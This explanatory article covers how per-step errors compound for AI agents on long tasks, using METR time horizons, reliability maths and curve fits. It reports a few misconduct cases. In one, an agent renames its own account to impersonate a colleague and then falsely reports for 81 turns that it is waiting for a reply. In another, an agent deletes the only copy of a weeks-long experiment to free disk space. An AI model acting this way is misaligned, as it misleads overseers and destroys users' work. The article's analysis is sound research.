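# How errors at single steps compound into low success for AI agents on long tasks

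## What counts as a long task for an AI agent, and how is success on it measured?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing one action after another until it submits a result. Agents write software, analyse data and look for weaknesses in computer systems. An agent can do nearly every part of a long job correctly and still submit a wrong result, because the chances of success at each step multiply together, so the overall chance of success falls as steps are added. This limits what people can delegate to agents and complicates safety testing, because AI developers judge what harm a model could do partly by whether it completes whole tasks.

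Any claim about long tasks needs a measure of length and a definition of success. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### One task, from first command to score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's method, includes a task called munge_data. The agent receives data files in one format and examples of how they should look in another. It must work out the conversion rules from the examples and write a Python script that applies them. The task takes a skilled person about 56 minutes.

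A program called a scaffold connects the model to the computer. In the simpler of METR's two designs, the model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the run reaches a usage limit. On munge_data, the model might list the files, print some examples, guess the rules, write the script, run it, compare the output with the examples, repair the script, and submit. In the other design, before each command, the model drafts a plan, proposes three commands that use the plan and three that don't, and scores all six twice. The scaffold then executes the command with the highest average score.

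A step is a unit of work within a task that can be right or wrong, and how finely to divide a task into steps is a choice. The run above is listed as eight steps, but it could reasonably be divided into three (infer the rules, write the script, check it) or into one step per command. A figure for reliability per step therefore means little unless its author states how the task was divided. METR wrote 66 very small tasks, called "software atomic actions", each a single step that takes a person between one and thirty seconds. One is to identify which of four files most likely contains a password.

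Code in the task environment grades only the final result, not the steps, and METR converts the grade to success or failure. Where a task allows partial scores, METR sets a threshold for success, usually the same target score that its human testers were trying to reach. This measures end-to-end success, which means that the agent completes the whole task correctly on its own. A conversion script with one wrong rule can count the same as an empty file, because the score doesn't record how far the agent got.

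### Length in human time

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Counting an agent's commands would be a poor measure. On one task, Kwa and colleagues saw GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, use a separate command to write each line of a script, while the later o1-preview edited its files efficiently.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR had no successful attempt, its researchers estimated the length. The 2025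 suite held 170 tasks: 66 atomic actions, 97 tasks from HCAST that take from one minute to thirty hours, and seven machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

The skilled person in this definition is a newcomer to the project. When METR gave outside contractors some real issues from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so "a one-hour task" is best read as one that takes a skilled newcomer an hour.

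The times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated in a March post on its modelling assumptions that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

A task is long in this sense only if its parts depend on one another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its measurements, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, which a thousand people could do in parallel, rather than a thousand-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This restriction matters for compounding because an early error in a debugging session can spoil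 everything that comes after it, whereas an error in one of a thousand separate problems affects only that problem.

### From repeated runs to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the 2025 paper. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

success probability = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

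Here t is the task's length, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the expression inside σ by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

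The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and the gap is fivefold, β is about 0.86, and the curve predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person 24 minutes, 50% at two hours and 20% at ten hours. Success falls gradually with task length, so the agent fails some tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and completes some much longer ones.

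METR chose this curve because it is simple and fits fairly well, not because of any assumption about steps. Whether the decline matches what multiplying the success rates of individual steps would predict is a separate question.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its two ends cannot move independently, and better results on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and replaced every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes with a success. Although this only improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on trivial tasks had flattened the whole curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

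The 50% in the name is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation in its results therefore came from differences between tasks of similar length, and much less came from chance within a task.

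### What the number does not mean

An agent's horizon describes how hard a task it can manage, measured by how long the task takes people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

A task shorter than the horizon is not necessarily safe to hand over, either. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a January 2026 METR post about misreadings of the work that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at such levels. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

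The time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method in other areas, horizons for mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize single mistakes. An agent that breaks its script can usually see the error message and try again. Mistakes in real work are often harder to undo, and they give the example of a chess game, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. METR's curves therefore describe agents that can easily repair their mistakes, and success might fall off faster where repair is harder.

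### The state of play in late 2026

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The tasks then began to be too easy for the best models, so METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that were eight hours or longer. Only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and the rest were estimates.

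Claude Opus 4.6 followed a month later, at about twelve hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that such intervals widen greatly when a benchmark is nearly saturated. An agent that passes almost every task in the suite leaves little evidence of where it would start to fail. In May, METR added a notice to its measurements page that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

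The replacement came on 20 November 2026 with METR's new results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the 50% success level that METR's headline figures use. The length of the tasks that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

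Results were weaker on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the models graded arguments less well than people did. It also reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. The direction of change is clear, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

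METR's estimate of the doubling time is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

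Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

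### What a failure is evidence of

These measurements inform decisions about safety. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading AI developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful task. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it.

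An inability argument based on end-to-end scores relies on evidence from agents working alone. Uplift concerns a person working with the model, who might ask for one piece at a time, discard the bad ones and continue from the good ones. If an agent fails end-to-end tests because small errors accumulate, it could fail almost every time and still help that person a great deal.

When METR announced its first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it remarked that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. Kwa and colleagues also sorted 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 by cause. In 16 of them, the agent gave up early and submitted an answer that was nonsensical or that it had not checked. Seven runs failed because of faulty reasoning, and six because of a bad plan or a poor choice of tool. Giving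 up early looks more like a lapse than a missing skill, although an agent might also give up because it can't do the next step. These 32 runs are also thin evidence about current models, since o1 dates from 2024. Still, an agent's failure on a long harmful task may not show that it lacks the skills the task needs.

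## How do small failure rates per step multiply into near-zero success?

Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and a task has 100 steps that must all be right. The agent will fail that task nearly two times in three. To see why, let p₁ be the chance that the first step is right, p₂ the chance that the second is right once the first is, and so on up to the last step, number n. The chance that all of them are right is the product:

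S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step has the same success rate p, this becomes:

S = pⁿ

S is end-to-end success, provided that the task succeeds exactly when all its steps do. Each multiplication keeps only a share of the runs that were still free of errors. Out of 1,000 runs at p = 0.99, about 990 survive the first step, 980 the second, 904 the tenth and 366 the hundredth. Other values of p give these chances of success on the whole task:

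| Success per step (p) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.7% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts.

The chance of a perfect run is roughly the same, between 35% and 37%, for 10 steps at a per-step success rate of 0.90, 100 steps at 0.99 and 1,000 steps at 0.999. In each case the number of steps times the failure rate is one, so the agent makes one error per run on average. When failure rates are small, the chance of a perfect run depends almost entirely on this expected number of errors, because pⁿ is close to exp(−n(1 − p)). That chance is about 37% with one expected error, about 14% with two and less than 1% with five.

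Cutting the same task into smaller steps raises the per-step success rate p without making the agent any better. Splitting each of ten steps with a 90% success rate into ten equally hard smaller steps gives 100 steps that each succeed 98.95% of the time, but the agent's chance of completing the task is unchanged.

### How many steps an agent can complete

Taking logarithms of S = pⁿ and solving for n gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s:

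H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here H is the length, in steps, of the longest task an agent can complete with probability s, whereas METR's horizon is measured in human time. For s = 0.5, H is about 7 steps if the agent's success rate per step, p, is 0.9, 69 if p is 0.99, and 693 if p is 0.999. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes H 3.1 times shorter, whatever p is. If the required rate is 99%, H is only about ten steps even when p is 0.999.

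This formula is the first proposition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), where it supports the optimistic conclusion that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete when accuracy is already high. When p is near 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the task length at which success falls to 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.909 removes 9% of the failures and adds less than one step to that length. The same gain of 0.9 percentage points from 0.99 to 0.999 removes 90% of the failures and adds more than 600 steps.

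Scores on short tests can therefore level off while the length of the tasks that models complete keeps growing exponentially. If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the scores barely change, but the task length at which a model succeeds half the time doubles with each gain, from 69 steps to 138 to 277. Sinha and colleagues warn that investors who look only at short tests may underrate the returns from larger models. Although these gains are small in percentage points, each one requires developers to remove half of the remaining errors, and the formula doesn't guarantee that they can keep doing so.

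### What the formula assumes

The formula S = pⁿ assumes that every step must succeed, failures are independent, p is the same at every step, and the agent never repairs an error. The 37% chance of success for the 100-step task at p = 0.99 depends on all four assumptions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison rather than a confirmed law. Actual success rates fall both above and below its predictions.

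Suppose first that the agent can make any two errors and still succeed. It makes no errors in 37% of runs, exactly one in another 37% and exactly two in 18%, so success rises to 92%. Many real tasks have some slack like this. A clumsy but working function still passes its tests, and a fruitless search only wastes time. The n in the formula should count only the steps the result depends on, which can be far fewer than the actions in an agent's log.

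The product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ doesn't require steps to be independent, because each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Multiplying success rates measured across all runs, or on steps tested separately, does assume independence. Suppose an agent attempts a 100-step task 100 times, completing 99 runs perfectly and getting every step wrong in the other. It gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of tasks, whereas multiplying 0.99 over 100 steps would predict about 37%. For the same overall error rate, more runs are error-free when the errors cluster in a few runs.

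Agents' errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step labels on agents' runs to see what follows a mistake. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held indefinitely, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. Treating errors as independent at that 4.8% rate gives a 25% chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without a mistake. The calculation should use the 3.0% rate instead, because that rate applies while a run has no mistakes so far, and the chance is then 43%.

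*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on small jobs in simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and fetching a value. The models did these jobs separately and also in chains of up to 20, where later jobs could depend on earlier ones. Multiplying the separate pass rates for each model and service, which assumes that jobs fail independently, predicted 41% success on the 20-job chains. The models achieved 74%, or 61% when two chains that no model ever completed are included.

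Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that failures are correlated, because a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a given service tends to succeed at the later ones too. The other is that grading covers only the final job and the earlier results that matter to it, so an agent can pass without completing all 20 jobs. The result is good evidence against multiplying separately measured pass rates, but it can't show how strongly failures are correlated because they don't measure how much each explanation contributes.

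Using the average p in the formula gives a close estimate when success rates vary slightly between steps. With 50 steps at 99.5% and 50 at 98.5%, success is again 37%, regardless of order. Variation can only lower success, because equal rates give the highest product for a given average. If 98 steps are certain to succeed and two have a 50% chance, the average is still 99%, but success is 25%. Extrapolating from early steps is a larger risk, because Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls over the course of a long task. In the first example, someone who tested only the first 50 steps, at 99.5%, would forecast 61% for the whole task instead of 37%.

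Agents can succeed at much longer tasks if they correct their own errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs four in five of those errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 346.

This example treats repair as instant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a more realistic model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance r of becoming clean again. After 100 steps, about 5% of runs are clean if r = 0, compared with about 60% if r = 25%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. In this model, recovery slows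 the exponential decline but does not stop it. Even with r = 25%, the share of surviving runs eventually halves about every 150 steps.

How often agents recover in practice depends heavily on the kind of work. Rahman and colleagues examined 2,518 runs and found that, after a first mistake, agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use (here, tasks in an interactive terminal). The software agents usually overlooked their mistakes, but a failing test or an error message exposed them. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

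Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent failed to recover from a mistake. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Few of those turns contained a new error, but the run failed because the agent never rechecked an early belief.

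### From missile parts to language models

Engineers encountered this arithmetic long before AI agents existed. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to Germany's V-1 missile programme in the Second World War. By their account, the first ten missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, although the builders had used high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant to the programme, worked out that if a system functions only when every component functions, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. A missile with enough parts can therefore be unreliable even if each part is reliable.

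Reliability engineers call this a series system, by analogy with an electrical circuit in which one broken component stops the current. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, says the rule applies when components fail independently, at least until the first failure, and the first failure brings down the system. The components may differ, as steps may in the general product above. The usual remedy is redundancy. If either of two independent parts can do a job and each works 90% of the time, the pair works 99% of the time.

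NIST also restricts the series rule to components that can't be replaced, or to the time before the first failure. The comparison with agents is weakest here because an agent, unlike a missile in flight, can usually have its faults fixed, for example by rewriting a faulty line of code.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the product rule to language models in the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. LeCun let e be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He added that this is "not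 fixable (without a major redesign)".

In posts quoted on a Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but denies that it can remove the problem. He proposed instead a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and searches for a sequence that meets its objectives. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

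The argument seems strong because answers contain so many tokens. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of a correct answer would halve about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, were 1%, and about every 700 if it were 0.1%. A few pages of text would then almost always contain a fatal error. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that e is constant, that errors are independent and that they can't be undone.

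The best-known reply to the assumption that a model cannot recover from its errors comes from a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. A commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can state a wrong answer, then detect the error and correct it, so errors need not accumulate steadily.

This reply depends on what e means. LeCun defines a token as fatal only if no correct answer can follow it. If readers judge an answer by its conclusion, a wrong intermediate claim isn't fatal, because the model can still write "that's wrong" and continue. The rate of fatal tokens can then be far lower than the rate of mistaken ones. It can also vary within an answer, since the model can't go on to correct a mistake in the final line.

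Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that all tokens carry equal risk. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and they argue that serious errors occur mainly at these key tokens. Their formula gives the k key tokens one error rate and the remaining n − k tokens a much lower one. If key tokens are always 9% of the text, success still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Their argument against exponential decay therefore requires k to grow more slowly than the text, perhaps up to some maximum. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

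Later models supply stronger evidence against a constant error rate per token. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The models had to do all the steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons first, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. R1 produces many more tokens than V3 on the same problem, so it should have done worse if every token carried the same risk of a fatal error, but the extra tokens helped.

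LeCun may well be right that e never reaches zero, and these results don't prove that success stays high at every length. But the practical forecast has held up poorly. Agents built on models that still write one token at a time now reportedly finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week.

Whether success must eventually decline towards zero depends on whether some errors cannot be repaired. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system alternates between being on track and off track. If it goes off track at 3% of steps and has a 25% chance of returning at each later step, the chance of being on track settles at about 89%, however long the task. Adding even a small chance of permanent failure, as Wang and colleagues do, restores the exponential decline.

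The return rate cannot be taken for granted, either. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback. It also proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix, which would offset part of the benefit of making fewer errors.

LeCun's argument may therefore apply better to agents' actions than to models' text. A model can revise almost anything in its reasoning before it answers, but an agent also sends messages, makes payments and deletes files, actions it may be unable to undo. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. No later step could recover the experiment, yet the benchmark still scored the run as a success.

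## Does agents' success fall with task length as the multiplication predicts?

The formula S = pⁿ needs a count of steps, but METR measures tasks in human time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, connected the two by treating each minute that a person would spend on a task as a step. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, provided it hasn't failed already. This is a constant hazard rate, and it makes success fall exponentially with length:

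S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the agent's half-life, the length over which its success rate halves. The half-life is also the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at one length should succeed 81% of the time at twice that length.

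Ord uses this to explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work just by doing a day's work twice. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model's predictions also don't depend on how finely a task is cut into steps. An hour's work has the same predicted chance of success whether it is treated as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. This holds only if every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, which is a strong assumption for tasks as varied as METR's.

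Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. He left a formal comparison of the fits for future work.

### The 80% horizon as a test

Because the half-life fixes the whole curve, it also fixes the horizon for any other success rate q, which is h × ln(q) / ln(0.5). The 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. (The paper's PDF gives 1/70 for 99.9% as well, which is a misprint. The copy of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* on Ord's website has the right figure.)

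Ord checked the 80% prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then the best model METR had measured. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Under a constant hazard, that means a 1.2% chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is 0.25 of the 50% horizon instead of the predicted 0.32. Ord considered that close enough, given how noisy the results were.

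Later models fit the prediction less well. The table below adds GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which copied them from METR's report, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from the corrections METR published in March 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR's curve | Ratio of METR's 80% and 50% horizons |
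|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

All four ratios are below 0.32, so success falls more gradually than the half-life model predicts. But both of METR's horizons come from the same fitted curve, and several things can make that curve too flat.

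Part of the gap in Ord's original test came from a mistake in METR's analysis. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which lowered the 80% horizons of all models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 date from before the correction.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If a task listed as taking 20 minutes really takes two hours, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. METR estimated that without this noise, Opus 4.6's horizons would be 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rises from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still about half of what a constant hazard predicts. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

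There is little evidence from other kinds of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential and METR's logistic to AI models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which curve is used, but it is weak evidence for either shape, since very different curves can produce the same ranking.

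### Letting the hazard rate change

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The curve has two adjustable numbers:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve along the time axis, and the shape k determines how the hazard rate changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If k is above 1, the hazard rises during the task, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first.

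The same curve, written in terms of the 50% horizon h, is S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k), which is easier to compare with the half-life model. If a task doubles in length, the new chance of success is the old one raised to the power 2^k. That power is about 1.5 when k is 0.6, and 2 under a constant hazard. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks when k is 0.6, compared with 25% under a constant hazard.

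Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports estimates between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

The result changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra adjustable number can always fit at least as well as the simpler curve it contains.

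This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models attempted largely the same tasks. Anything about the tasks that flattens the curve, such as errors in the human times, would flatten it for every model. In METR's Weibull fits for Opus 4.6, correcting for those errors moves the two horizons closer together, which corresponds to a rise in k from about 0.5 to about 0.66. A mixture of easier and harder tasks can also produce a k below 1 even if the hazard is constant within every task, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper.

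Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. He expected its shape, k, to be closer to the human one, but it was similar to other agents', and its scale was similar to people's. The fitting mistake that METR corrected a month later probably explains part of this, since it had raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered their 80% horizons. A Weibull curve through the corrected horizons in the table has a shape of about 0.63, which is unremarkable for an agent.

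### What improves when models improve

According to Ord, k has changed little as models have got better. Instead, the scale has grown, stretching the whole curve towards longer tasks. This matches METR's original finding that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. Ord had pointed out that a constant hazard which halves every seven months would explain this, but any curve that stretches without changing shape would explain it equally well.

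Ord goes further in the web version of his original essay, arguing that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task lengthens all the horizons by that same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. This is true only if the hazard is constant. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, halving the hazard throughout makes every horizon about 3.2 times longer, and cutting it by about a third is enough to double them. If the hazard does fall as a task goes on, each doubling has required a smaller reduction in failures than the half-life model implies.

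### How people's success declines

People's success also falls with task length, but more slowly than agents' does. In METR's 2025 paper, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If the hazard were constant, their success rate would fall to 25% at three hours, 12.5% at six and about 6% at twelve, but Ord noticed that it was still above 20% at twelve hours. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 gives about 22% at twelve hours, while one with k = 0.6, a typical value for agents, gives 9%.

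The lower shape is an advantage only on longer tasks. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, but the person has a shape of 0.37 and the agent 0.6, the person is more likely to complete very long tasks. The agent is more reliable on tasks much shorter than 90 minutes, with an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes compared with about 4 for the person.

Why would people hold up better on long tasks? Ord suggested that they may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

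However, the comparison is imperfect because each agent has its own curve, while the human curve pools testers of different ability. Even if every tester had a constant hazard, the pooled curve would flatten, because the less able testers fail early and most successes on long tasks come from the best ones. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR's testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, which would inflate human success on long tasks, but this can't be checked without more data. A fairer test would give the same people tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to each person, as METR does for each model.

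### Which curve fits best

The Weibull curve fits agents' results about as well as the logistic curve that METR uses. By Ord's account, Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better. METR reached a similar result with a stricter test. It left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining results, and checked how well the curve predicted the left-out results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, and the Weibull did about as well as the ordinary logistic.

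The hazard wouldn't be constant under the logistic either. If we treat METR's curve as a survival curve, its hazard falls steadily as tasks get longer whenever the slope β is 1 or less, or equivalently, whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. All the later models in the table meet this condition, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right on the boundary.

No simple curve fits well everywhere. Under a constant hazard, a 30-minute task exposes an agent to 15 times as much risk as a 2-minute task, or about five times as much with a Weibull shape of 0.6. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between those two lengths. A flexible curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better than a logistic with a shared slope did.

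### Extrapolating from a five-hour horizon

The curves predict similar success rates near the 50% horizon but very different ones far from it. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.5. The logistic curve in the last row matches the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 at the 50% and 80% horizons, the two that METR reports.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task | Success on a 100-hour task |
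|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 4 min | 97 min | 6% | 0.0001% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 2 min 43 s | 85 min | 9% | 0.003% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 16 s | 45 min | 20% | 1.5% |
| Logistic | 34 s | 45 min | 27% | 10% |

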